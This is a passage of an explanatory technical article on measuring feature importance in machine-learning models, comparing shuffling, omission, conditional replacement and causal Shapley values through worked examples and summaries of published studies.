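| X only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Z only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each bit | 0 | −1/4 |

With joint draws, the light is always off, so there is nothing to explain. Revealing either bit first raises the expected output by 1/2, and then revealing the other lowers it by 1/2, so the changes cancel in the average. With separate draws, the scores account for the difference between the light being off and being on half of the time, as it would be if the bits were unrelated.

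The papers don't contradict each other, since one measures the strength of arrows and the other explains departures from an average. But "randomise the features" can mean either of two procedures, and a citation to Janzing is not enough to tell which one an analyst used. Joint draws seem better for explaining predictions. The argument about isolated attackers does not apply there, because someone with the whole dataset can see how the features vary together. However, with joint draws, a combination that never varies in the data, like the matching bits, can get no credit for keeping the output constant.

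The difference between joint and separate draws is often small. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends hiring people who are male and good at lifting. Men make up 90% of applicants, and the half of applicants who lift well are all men. For a man who lifts well, the scores for sex and lifting are 0.05 and 0.45 with joint draws, and 0.075 and 0.475 with separate draws. The choice of distribution matters more here, as uniform draws give each feature 0.375.

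### When randomising one feature misses an influence

Randomisation can also miss a feature's influence when it is applied to one feature at a time. Suppose a sender transmits a fair bit as five copies, and the receiver takes the majority value. If we randomise one copy, the other four still form a majority, so the output doesn't change and that copy has a causal strength of zero. The same is true of every other copy, even though the five together determine the output. Janzing and colleagues show more generally that with 2k + 1 copies, randomising any k of them has no effect, while randomising all of them destroys 1 bit of information.

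Between these extremes the result depends on how we replace the copies. The table gives the loss in bits for five copies.

| Copies removed | Omission | Separate random draws | Joint random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Omitting copies of the bit has no effect until the last one is gone, because any remaining copy reveals the bit. With separate draws, randomising three copies changes the result only if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 1/8. With joint draws, the three replacements always agree and form a majority, so the result changes with a probability of 1/2. Separate draws had the larger effect for the warning light, but joint draws do here, so neither is always more sensitive.

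An auditor who randomised one copy at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, which is the error that Janzing and colleagues criticise in omission. Randomising worked for the two matching thermometers because the forecast ignored the second one, but a majority vote uses all of its duplicates, so the mechanism itself compensates when one is randomised. *Knockouts, Robustness and Cell Cycles* (2010), which builds on Ay and Krakauer's work, describes the same pattern in models of cells, where a component may compensate for losing either of two similar inputs but fail when both are missing.

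Duplicates can also lower a score without reducing it to zero. Ay and Krakauer consider an output that copies one of N identical inputs, chosen at random each time. Randomising one input makes the output wrong with probability 1/(2N). The strength of each input is therefore 1 bit with one input, 0.42 bits with two and 0.07 bits with ten.

### When cutting more arrows matters less

Replacing more inputs can do less damage when the causes are not independent, as Janzing and colleagues show with an example they credit to Bastian Steudel. They prove that, with separate draws, replacing more inputs always does at least as much damage if the arrows all point to the same variable and the causes in the smaller set are independent of each other and of that variable's remaining causes.

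Return to the warning light with X = Z, but let both bits be 0 in 90% of cases. If we cut only the wire from X, the strength is h(0.9) = 0.47 bits. If we cut both wires and draw separately, the light stays off with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the strength is −log₂ 0.82 = 0.29 bits. (The paper's text lists Z→X and X→Y as the larger set, but its formula is the one for the two arrows into Y.)

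When only the wire from X is cut, a forecaster who sees Z = 1 still expects X to be 0, its usual value, and so gives the light a 90% chance of being on. The light is actually off, so the forecaster incurs a loss of 3.3 bits. This happens in one case in ten and accounts for most of the average loss. When both wires are cut, the forecaster can no longer use Z, so it gives the light an 18% chance of being on every time and never incurs such a large loss.

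A set of arrows can be weaker than one of the arrows in it, but strengths add up when the arrows have different targets. If n variables each copy the same coin toss, the arrows to them have a total strength of n bits, although the toss contains only one bit of information.

### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values deal with redundancy by revealing the features in every possible order. Suppose all five copies of the bit are 1, so the majority is 1, and the average output is 1/2. With joint draws, the third copy revealed raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the other four change nothing. Each copy is third in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/10. This is better than five zeros, but the scores still shrink as copies are added. With 101 copies, each would score about 0.005, and a list of the most important features might include none of them.

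The method also requires a lot of computation because, as Janzing and colleagues note, the number of subsets doubles with every feature. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Software therefore samples the subsets and the replacement values, which adds random error. In the bicycle model, Merrick and Taly estimated the score for the hour of the day from 100 replacement cases and got −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

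An alternative is to score sets directly. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, argue that the score of a set should not be the sum of its members' scores. Their example is a cloud service that fails only if two components fail together. When both are healthy, either one is enough to explain why the service works, so each scores 1 and the pair also scores 1. For an outcome y and a set C of variables fixed at their actual values, the score is

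1 − log P(Y = y | do(C)) / log P(Y = y).

The score is 1 if fixing the set guarantees the outcome and 0 if fixing it leaves the outcome's probability unchanged. The method tests all single variables, then all pairs, and so on, until some set reaches a chosen threshold. For the five copies, with a threshold of 1, it would reject every single copy and every pair, and return all ten sets of three. The search is quick when a small set is enough, but if only large sets explain the outcome, the number of subsets to test grows exponentially with the number of features here too.

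## What if randomising produces inputs that never occur?

When two features depend on each other, drawing one of them at random creates combinations that are rare or absent in the data. A shuffled table of houses may contain one with eight rooms and the floor area of a garage, and the model will still predict a price for it. If the data contain no such house, that price may be arbitrary, and so may any score calculated from it.

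The 2013 definition of causal strength faces the same problem, because it assumes that the mechanism P(y|x,z) is defined for combinations that never occur. For example, when the two bits behind the warning light always match, the arrow from X to the light still has a strength of one bit. If the light were broken and never came on, the strength would be zero. An observer would see matching bits and a dark light in both cases, so observation alone can't show which strength is right.

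Janzing and colleagues point out that the observed distribution determines the strength if every combination of causes has some chance of occurring. But the data can still contain few examples of some combinations. If one bit in a hundred arrives wrong, 1,000 observations contain about ten mismatched pairs. After the cut, half of all pairs are mismatched, so half of the calculation depends on what the light did in those ten observations.

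### Four models that fit equally well

For trained models, the problem is easiest to see when one feature is an exact copy of another. Let X and Z always be equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X. Each of the four models in this table predicts Y perfectly. The other columns give the increase in squared error from each procedure.

| Model | Shuffle X | Shuffle Z | Shuffle both together | Refit without X |
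|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (x + z)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10x − 9z | 200 | 162 | 2 | 0 |

If the coefficient of x is a, replacing x with an independent x′ changes the output by a(x′ − x). The average of (x′ − x)² is 2, so the average squared error rises by 2a². Refitting the model without X and conditional replacement both give X a score of zero in every row, as they would for any feature that exactly copies another.

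No test on real data can distinguish these models, so the one an analyst gets depends on the learning algorithm. Least squares with a penalty on large coefficients gives (x + z)/2, while a procedure that adds features one at a time until the fit is perfect gives x or z. A critic can therefore argue that the shuffling scores, which range from 0 to 200, reflect accidents of training and provide no information about how X is related to Y.

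The reply is that the four models do rely on X differently, and that the scores describe the models correctly. Suppose X and Z are the two thermometers, and X starts reading one degree too high. The first model's forecast is then one degree too high, the second's is unaffected, the third's is off by half a degree and the fourth's by ten. An engineer would want to know this before the fault occurs, and neither refitting nor conditional replacement would reveal it. The reply also doesn't depend on the assumption from 2013, because a model's code defines its output for every input.

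Exact copies are unusual, but near-copies cause almost the same trouble. Suppose Z is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and Y is X plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A linear model fitted by least squares to 1,000 cases will get the sum of the two coefficients right to within about 0.01, but the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.95. Two analysts with different samples from the same process could easily get coefficients of 0.1 and 1.9 for X, which would give it shuffling scores of 0.02 and 7.2.

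### Forests and neural networks away from the data

Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; revised with Zhou in 2021) that shuffling gives misleading results whenever features are dependent and the model is flexible. They note that if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on simulated data with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent, except that in one version the first two had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, shuffled each feature in turn and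 ranked the features by the increase in loss. They repeated this 50 times.

When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the first two were correlated, the linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

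In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weight of the two correlated features to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of cases. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, their estimated average rank stayed at 5 or above even with 5,000 cases, while the correct average was 4, counting up from the least important feature.

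In their explanation, a tree divides the space of inputs into rectangles and predicts the average of the training cases in each one. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, there are no training cases in the corner where the first is high and the second is low, so the rectangle covering that corner has to extend to where there are some. In some trees it reaches cases where both features are high, and in others cases where both are low. The forest averages these trees, so its output in the corner depends on both features, even if only one of them affects the target.

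Hooker and Mentch confirmed this with a target that equalled the first feature plus noise. Where there was data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first feature, as they should. In the empty corners, the predictions also changed with the second feature. Shuffling moves many cases into those corners, so the irrelevant second feature gets a positive score.

This doesn't fully explain why both scores rise when both features matter. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. They also trained 100 neural networks on data from the same process and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than close to it. This variation increases the loss after shuffling and so inflates the score.

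### Remedies that change the question

Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives, which are conditional replacement, refitting, and two combinations of them. In the first combination, the analyst shuffles the feature and then trains a new model, which will learn to ignore the feature. This keeps the number of inputs the same. In the second, the analyst draws the feature's new values conditional on the other features and then trains a new model.

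Conditional replacement is also called conditional permutation. Strobl and others proposed it in 2008, and Debeer and Strobl returned to it in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (2020). In the simulation, all four alternatives ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. Hooker and Mentch also prove that for linear models the scores are all proportional to the feature's squared coefficient times the variance that remains in it once the other features are known.

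This remaining variance is small for a feature with a close substitute, so all four alternatives give the two correlated features lower scores than independent features with the same weight. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect, and say that dividing by the remaining variance can correct for it in a linear model. Janzing and colleagues object to omission because it has this same effect. The four alternatives avoid off-distribution inputs by measuring only what a feature adds to the others, so they don't measure how much the model uses the feature.

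The same ambiguity affects their example with real data. They trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. They warn that an analyst who used the first ranking to select features might choose temperature instead of the year feature and harm later analysis. That is a good reason to retrain when selecting features. But the low ranking after retraining doesn't show that the original forest made little use of temperature, because a retrained forest can use other features that follow the seasons.

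### A second look at the simulation

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the first simulation with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. They wanted replacements that stay close to the data, and their main method has four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by matching ranks, so that the lowest value becomes the lowest normal score, and so on.
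2. Predict the feature under study from the others, and record the errors of these predictions.
3. Shuffle the errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the feature's original scale.

A house with many rooms then gets a new floor area that is plausible for that many rooms. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

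They treated conditional importance as the correct measure, by which each of the two correlated features should score 0.033, compared with 0.167 when features are independent. Free shuffling gave about 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and more for the random forest. The restricted method came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the network, and was more variable for the forest.

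Free shuffling gives exactly 0.167 for the true function, since the feature has a weight of 1 and a variance of 1/12, and twice that variance is 1/6. Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count every score well above 0.033 as inflated. The linear model and the network correctly measured how strongly the output responds to the feature, and only the forest's score was distorted by that standard. As in the experiments that Janzing and colleagues ran on Shapley values, which method does better depends mostly on what is taken as the truth. In the rerun, unlike in Hooker and Mentch's work, the neural networks' scores were hardly distorted. These networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, so they had learned the true function almost perfectly.

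The more worrying result comes from real data on Boston house prices, with 506 records and 13 features. The worst distortion occurred in a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the residential zoning feature raised the model's squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only 84. Restricted shuffling raised the model's error by 0.72.

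SHAP had the same problem. For a house worth $8,800, the regression predicted a price of $6,000, but SHAP attributed $448,000 to the tax rate. Its calculation included a predicted price of about −$1 million, which Borgonovo and colleagues point out is unrealistic.

Linear models were the safe choice in Hooker and Mentch's simulation because the target was a weighted sum with little noise and the models contained no products of features. On the housing data, the random forest was the least affected, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and can't predict a negative one. This limits its errors on inputs far from that data, whereas a product of two features can grow without limit.

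A large gap between free and restricted shuffling does not prove that a model extrapolated badly. In the simulation, restricting the shuffling cuts even the true function's score by a factor of five, because the features overlap. For a neural network on the housing data, the score for highway access was about 300% higher with free shuffling. Overlap alone might explain that gap, but it can't explain predicted house prices of minus a million dollars. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the model's predictions with and without the restriction, which is a better test because it shows impossible outputs.

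### The case for conditional replacement

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas and colleagues argued for conditional replacement in Shapley values. A model learns from combinations of feature values that occur, and nobody has checked its output for the others. An explanation that averages over impossible applicants or patients mixes the model's tested behaviour with behaviour that will never matter. Conditional averages avoid this by using only combinations that occur with the known feature values of the case.

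The difficulty is estimating them. Janzing and colleagues, who reject the aim, describe one of the methods that Aas and colleagues use. It measures the distance d between the case and each sample in the data, using only the known features and allowing for their scales and correlations. Each sample gets a weight of

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

and the value function is the weighted average of the model's outputs when the unknown features come from the samples. The bandwidth σ² is 0.1 by default. If one feature is known, a sample one standard deviation away gets a weight of 0.007, so only close matches count. With a very large σ², all the weights would be equal, and the method would turn into marginal replacement. An analyst who has to choose σ² is therefore choosing a point between the two sides of the dispute.

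Close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows, so the estimates get worse. Other methods don't remove the uncertainty. In the housing regression, Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. The zoning feature then scored 54, compared with 0.72 under their main method, although both methods are meant to keep the inputs realistic.

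Even a perfect estimate would not distinguish the four models with identical features. They give the same output for every real case, so they have the same conditional Shapley values, even though one of them ignores X. Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include the choice of value function among the assumptions they want every study to report.

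### Models that can recognise a test

A dishonest developer can also exploit artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) demonstrates an attack on SHAP and on LIME, another method that explains a prediction by altering the inputs. The developer builds a system that tries to tell real cases from altered ones, and sends the real ones to a biased model and the altered ones to a harmless model. The system then makes biased decisions about real people, but an auditor who relies on altered cases sees mostly harmless decisions.

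One test of the attack used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, and a model that discriminated by race. Both methods correctly identified race as the most important feature when the detector was poor, but neither did when it was accurate. SHAP was harder to fool completely. Its explanations began to change when the detector had an F1 score of about 0.45 (1 is perfect), but only a very accurate detector hid the bias altogether.

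Such detectors are feasible because the altered cases can look very different from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025), a paper on defences against these attacks, plots COMPAS records and LIME's altered versions of them along the directions in which the data vary most, and the two groups are clearly distinguishable.

This weakens the reply that randomisation describes the model correctly. The combined system does ignore race for most artificial inputs, so a low score is an accurate average over those inputs, but it is useless to a defendant. Marginal replacement measures a model's behaviour on a particular mixture of inputs, so an auditor has to check whether that mixture resembles the cases the model will decide.

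Realistic replacements are harder for the detector to recognise, but if another column duplicates race, the auditor can't use them to tell which of the two columns the model uses.

### A model and the process it predicts

Hooker and Mentch trained a forest on data with only one relevant feature. In the empty corners of the feature space, the forest's output still changes with the irrelevant feature, so a positive shuffling score for that feature is correct about the forest. The score might be useful to an engineer, because it shows that a faulty reading could change the prediction. But it is wrong as a claim about the process that generated the data, since the feature has no effect on the target.

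Much of the disagreement arises because Hooker and Mentch judge a score by the coefficients of the process that generated the data, while Janzing and colleagues' argument about Shapley values concerns only the model's inputs and output. The objection therefore doesn't refute their argument, although the scores may still provide little information about how the model treats realistic cases.

The objection holds for claims about the world. A biologist with two measurements that always agree can't learn from observation which of them influences an outcome. Training a model and randomising its inputs doesn't help, because the answer depends on which of the equally good models the algorithm found. The biologist needs either an experiment that changes what one measurement records without changing what the other records, or an assumption that supplies the missing information. For example, if the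 biologist assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes, a few cases in which the measurements disagree may be enough to estimate both weights, but the estimates are only as reliable as that assumption.

The data can still be used to measure how much X and Z matter together. In the table of four models, shuffling X and Z together, so that each case gets both values from the same other case, raises the squared error by 2 for every model. The pairs all occur in the data, so no model has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch likewise consider removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining, the most reliable way they know to detect that features are compensating for each other. An analyst can therefore report that the pair matters a great deal and leave open how the influence divides between X and Z. In practice, choosing the groups is difficult because features often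 overlap partially and with several others.

### Staying close to the data

Some researchers look for a compromise that keeps the intervention but discards its least realistic results. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a method called ManifoldShap. The analyst chooses a region A that contains the realistic inputs, draws the unknown features by marginal replacement and averages the output only over draws that land in A. In symbols, the value function is

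v(S) = E[ f(X) · 1(X ∈ A) | do(X_S = x_S) ] / P( X ∈ A | do(X_S = x_S) ),

where 1(X ∈ A) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The model's behaviour outside A can't affect the result, which removes the opening that the attack on SHAP exploits, provided that the region excludes the inputs the detector would catch. The paper also proves that, among value functions of a certain form with this kind of robustness, ManifoldShap is the closest to the interventional one.

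How closely the method matches marginal replacement depends on the region A. Take the model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. If A contains only the matching pairs and we know that x₂ = 1, the method discards the half of the draws with x₁ = 0. The average over the rest is 1, the same as under conditional replacement, so the unused feature again gets half of the credit. If A also includes the mismatched pairs, the method discards nothing and gives the same result as marginal replacement. When features are exact copies, the method can't separate their effects without using off-distribution inputs, because the features differ only in those inputs.

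When two features are near-copies rather than exact copies, one can be changed slightly while the altered cases stay close to real ones. One of the measures that Borgonovo and colleagues propose does this by dividing a feature's range into short intervals, moving each case from one end of its interval to the other, and averaging the squared slope of the output. In the rerun of the simulation, this measure gave the two correlated features the same importance as the three independent features with equal weights, which correctly describes the function. For the models x, z, (x + z)/2 and 10x − 9z, the squared slopes in the direction of X are 1, 0, 0.25 and 100, so small steps would rank these models in the same order as shuffling does.

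However, small steps could miss a feature with a rare but large effect. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from any observed case, the slopes near the data may all be close to zero even though the model's predictions cover a large range. The method of Borgonovo and colleagues also works only for numerical features whose values can be divided into intervals, so it doesn't apply directly to a feature such as occupation.

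It is less clear whether the choice of replacement affects people who use explanations at work. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight made participants' decisions more accurate than seeing no explanation, but explanations made participants more confident. The researchers left out methods that learn what realistic data look like, because these need generative models that are often too slow for live fraud checks. Participants judged whether individual cases were risky and were not asked to find out which features the model used, so the results don't show which replacement would serve an auditor better.

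## When is omission the right measure, and when is randomisation?

Someone who asks how much a feature matters may be asking about a model, about a dataset or about the world. It helps to separate three questions:

- Reliance: how much does this model's output depend on the value it receives for the feature?
- Information: how much does the feature add to what the other features already reveal about the target?
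- Effect: how would the target change if somebody changed the feature in the world?

Marginal replacement measures how much a model relies on a feature, because it keeps the model fixed and changes only its input. Omission measures how much information the feature adds about the target. It can be done by refitting the model without the feature or, if the model is optimal, by conditional replacement. Neither method measures the feature's causal effect on the target, which requires an experiment or data combined with causal assumptions.

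The answers can differ. The forecast that repeats the first of two matching thermometers relies on that thermometer's reading, though the reading adds no information to the second and doesn't affect the afternoon's weather. Raskutti and colleagues give an opposite example, in which M copies X and Y copies M. A model that predicts Y from M doesn't rely on X, and X adds no information once M is known, but changing X changes Y.

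### Senses in which a feature can be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues approach the problem by asking what a score of zero should mean. They define several kinds of irrelevance, which they call null importance:

- Functional: the output never changes when only this feature changes.
- Statistical: the feature and the target are independent, either on their own or given all the other features.
- Predictive: the best model of a given class does equally well without the feature.
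- Causal: P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every x.

They argue that a benchmark should compare two methods only if both target the same kind of irrelevance. Janzing and colleagues did not meet this standard in their experiments on linear models, because they judged conditional replacement by functional relevance.

A feature is functionally irrelevant exactly when it adds no information, provided that the target is an exact, smooth function of the features and each feature can still vary once the others are known. Duplicate features violate the second condition, as in the forecast that uses two matching thermometers but loses no accuracy without one of them.

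Raskutti and colleagues show the consequences in simulations with 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. In one simulation, the other six formed three pairs of near-copies, and the target depended on the average of each pair. Refitting without one feature at a time gave all six so little importance that they were hard to distinguish from the noise, while shuffling gave high scores to both members of each pair. In another simulation, the six features formed two chains in which each feature was the previous one plus noise, and only the last in each chain affected the target directly. A Shapley measure of predictive power assigned importance to the earlier features. This is an error if the aim is to measure what they add to the full set of features, but changing an earlier feature would change the target.

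Raskutti and colleagues do not place shuffling clearly in this scheme. They first mention it alongside refitting, as a measure of predictive value, but then group it with the functional methods in their simulations. The second grouping fits their results better, since shuffling flagged the same features as the other functional methods.

They also apply the scheme to fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as race. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the predictions unchanged. A model that never receives the attribute passes any test of reliance on it, but can fail both criteria if its other inputs carry the same information or depend on the attribute. Randomising race in such a model therefore doesn't show whether it meets either criterion.

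### A mortality model, a loan model and a drug

Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee tested the difference between reliance and information in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They used linear models, where a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the distance of its value from its mean. Conditional Shapley values move some of this credit between correlated features. One example uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has a mean of 0 and a value of 1, and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated. With correlation ρ, the expected output is 2 + 3ρ if only x₂ is known and 3 + 2ρ if only x₃ is known. The conditional Shapley values of x₂ and x₃ are therefore 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as the two features become identical.

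Their first test on real data used a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a model on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index, which correlates with waist circumference. Marginal replacement gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave it a positive share of the importance and reduced the shares of the other features. The conditional scores of the four inputs therefore depended on whether the analyst included a variable that the model never received.

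Conditional scores can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't take as input, and Chen and Janizek's group point out a use for this. If a bank removes a sensitive attribute from its model, the model may still reconstruct the attribute from other inputs, and conditional scores can reveal this. They add that a simple analysis of correlations would also find such substitutes. The score shows that predictions vary with the attribute, but not which inputs carry the information, which an auditor would need to know to fix the model.

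The second test concerned people who want to know how to get a loan. Chen and Janizek's group trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal Shapley value and again by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages and recorded how the predicted log odds of default changed. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

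This result was nearly inevitable, as Chen and Janizek's group explain, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. Ranking features by that value therefore puts the most effective changes first. The test confirms that marginal scores describe what happens when someone edits the model's inputs, but it provides little evidence about how to advise real applicants. Applicants cannot set their age to the average, and changing another feature, such as their number of open bank accounts, might also change features that the experiment held fixed.

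For the third test, Chen and Janizek's group used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value, once using conditional values and once using marginal values. Down to each position, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking. Both rankings did better than a random order.

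A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and may pick the wrong one. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.9, only the first affects the drug response, and the Lasso uses only the second. For a patient in whom both are one standard deviation above average, marginal replacement gives all the credit to the second gene, while conditional replacement gives 45% to the first. If the Lasso had picked the first gene instead, conditional replacement would have given 45% to the second. Because conditional replacement credits both genes in either case, the gene that affects the response gets onto the list. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, but it doesn't show which of the two genes affects the response.

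Changing the model worked about as well. Chen and Janizek's group repeated the test with an Elastic Net, a regression whose additional penalty on squared coefficients makes it spread weight across correlated genes. Marginal replacement then recovered more true genes than it had with the Lasso. The weakness in the first version therefore came largely from using a single sparse model to represent the data. Someone who wants to learn about the data can correct for that in either the explanation or the model. In this case, fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

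### Do the axioms of probability require conditional replacement?

Covert, Lundberg and Lee offer a more general argument for conditional replacement in *Explaining by Removing*. A classifier's output f(x) estimates the probability of Y given all the features. Once we remove some features, the output should estimate the probability of Y given the rest. These estimates must be consistent with each other. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance when the wind is from the west and a 10% chance otherwise, and thinks the two cases equally likely, they must give rain a 50% chance before learning the wind's direction.

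Let S be the known features, R the unknown ones and q any distribution over the inputs. The rules of probability leave only one option:

F(x_S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) q(x_R | x_S),

with the sum over x_R. If q is the real distribution of the data, this is conditional replacement. Covert, Lundberg and Lee prove the result for classifiers and for models that predict an average.

The uniqueness depends on the choice of q, however. If q treats all features as independent, the same formula means drawing each unknown feature separately from its own distribution. If q is uniform, it means drawing uniformly, and if q puts all its weight on one case, it means using that case as a fixed baseline. Covert, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that all of these methods obey the axioms. They call the real distribution the natural choice, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know what can be learned from the data,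 but the axioms don't require it.

Marginal replacement with joint draws, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, has a worse problem. For the warning light whose two bits always match, it gives a 0% chance that the light is on when neither bit is known, and a 50% chance when X is known, whether X is 0 or 1. No distribution q can produce these numbers. A forecaster who believed them would be certain that the light was off, but also certain to raise the chance that it is on to 50% after learning X, whatever its value.

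But the numbers apply to different situations. The first applies when nobody touches the bits, and the others apply when someone sets X and leaves Z alone. An engineer can be certain that the light is off now and also think that it would come on half the time if someone forced X to 1. The argument relies on a law that connects P(Y) with P(Y | X = x), but no such law connects P(Y) with P(Y | do(X = x)), because an intervention can make things happen that never happen otherwise. Each intervention has its own distribution, and the axioms hold within it.

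So the argument succeeds for information, where F(x_S) is supposed to be a forecast by someone who knows less, but it doesn't show how to measure a model's reliance on a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee partly agree. They accept that conditional replacement can credit features the model doesn't use, and write that interventional methods may be preferable for people interested in how the model calculates its predictions.

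Covert, Lundberg and Lee also use psychology to support conditional replacement, which gives more weight to plausible alternatives. Norm theory, proposed by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, holds that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. In a related study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who imagine how a bad outcome could have gone differently tend to remove a surprising detail rather than add one. The support is weak, because norm theory doesn't specify which comparison is normal. Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the same theory to argue for a different value function.

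### What neither operation can measure

Heskes and colleagues want explanations that reflect how features influence one another in the world. They use the same value function from which Janzing and colleagues derived marginal replacement, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features instead of the model's inputs, so changing one feature can change others.

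They illustrate the method with two features and the model f = βx₂, which ignores x₁. Both features have a mean of zero, and the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. In the simplest case, X₁ causes X₂. For example, the season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Setting X₁ first moves the expected output from 0 to αβx₁, while setting X₁ after X₂ does not change it. Averaging the two orders gives X₁ a score of ½αβx₁.

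Other causal structures can produce exactly the same data. The table shows the score of X₁ under each:

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

The model and the data are the same in all four rows, so any method that uses only the model and the data must give the same score in every row. But the causal score varies from row to row. Therefore, no way of omitting or randomising a model's inputs can measure effects in the world unless the analyst adds knowledge of the causal structure.

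Heskes and colleagues also trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the predictions to the season and distinguished the two days, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal explanation, which Heskes and colleagues find counterintuitive, is still the right one for someone who wants to know which inputs produced the two predictions, since the model received nearly the same temperature on both days.

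Their method requires a partial causal order of the features, not a complete causal graph. Here they assumed that the date affects the weather and not the reverse. The analyst also has to decide whether features on the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. An alternative version, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, gives the season the full αβx₁ but is more sensitive to mistakes in the graph. For example, if a model detects whether two independent bits differ, each bit scores 1/4 when they differ. If the analyst declares that the first bit comes before the second, the alternative version changes the scores to 0 and 1/2, although neither bit influences the other.

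Causal Shapley values still describe the model's output, however, and the output may respond to a change when the real target would not. SHAP's documentation contains a warning about this. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained a model on eight features and calculated its SHAP values. The three most important features were discounts, advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer had reported. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare the scores with the true effects:

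| Feature | What SHAP values suggest | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase |

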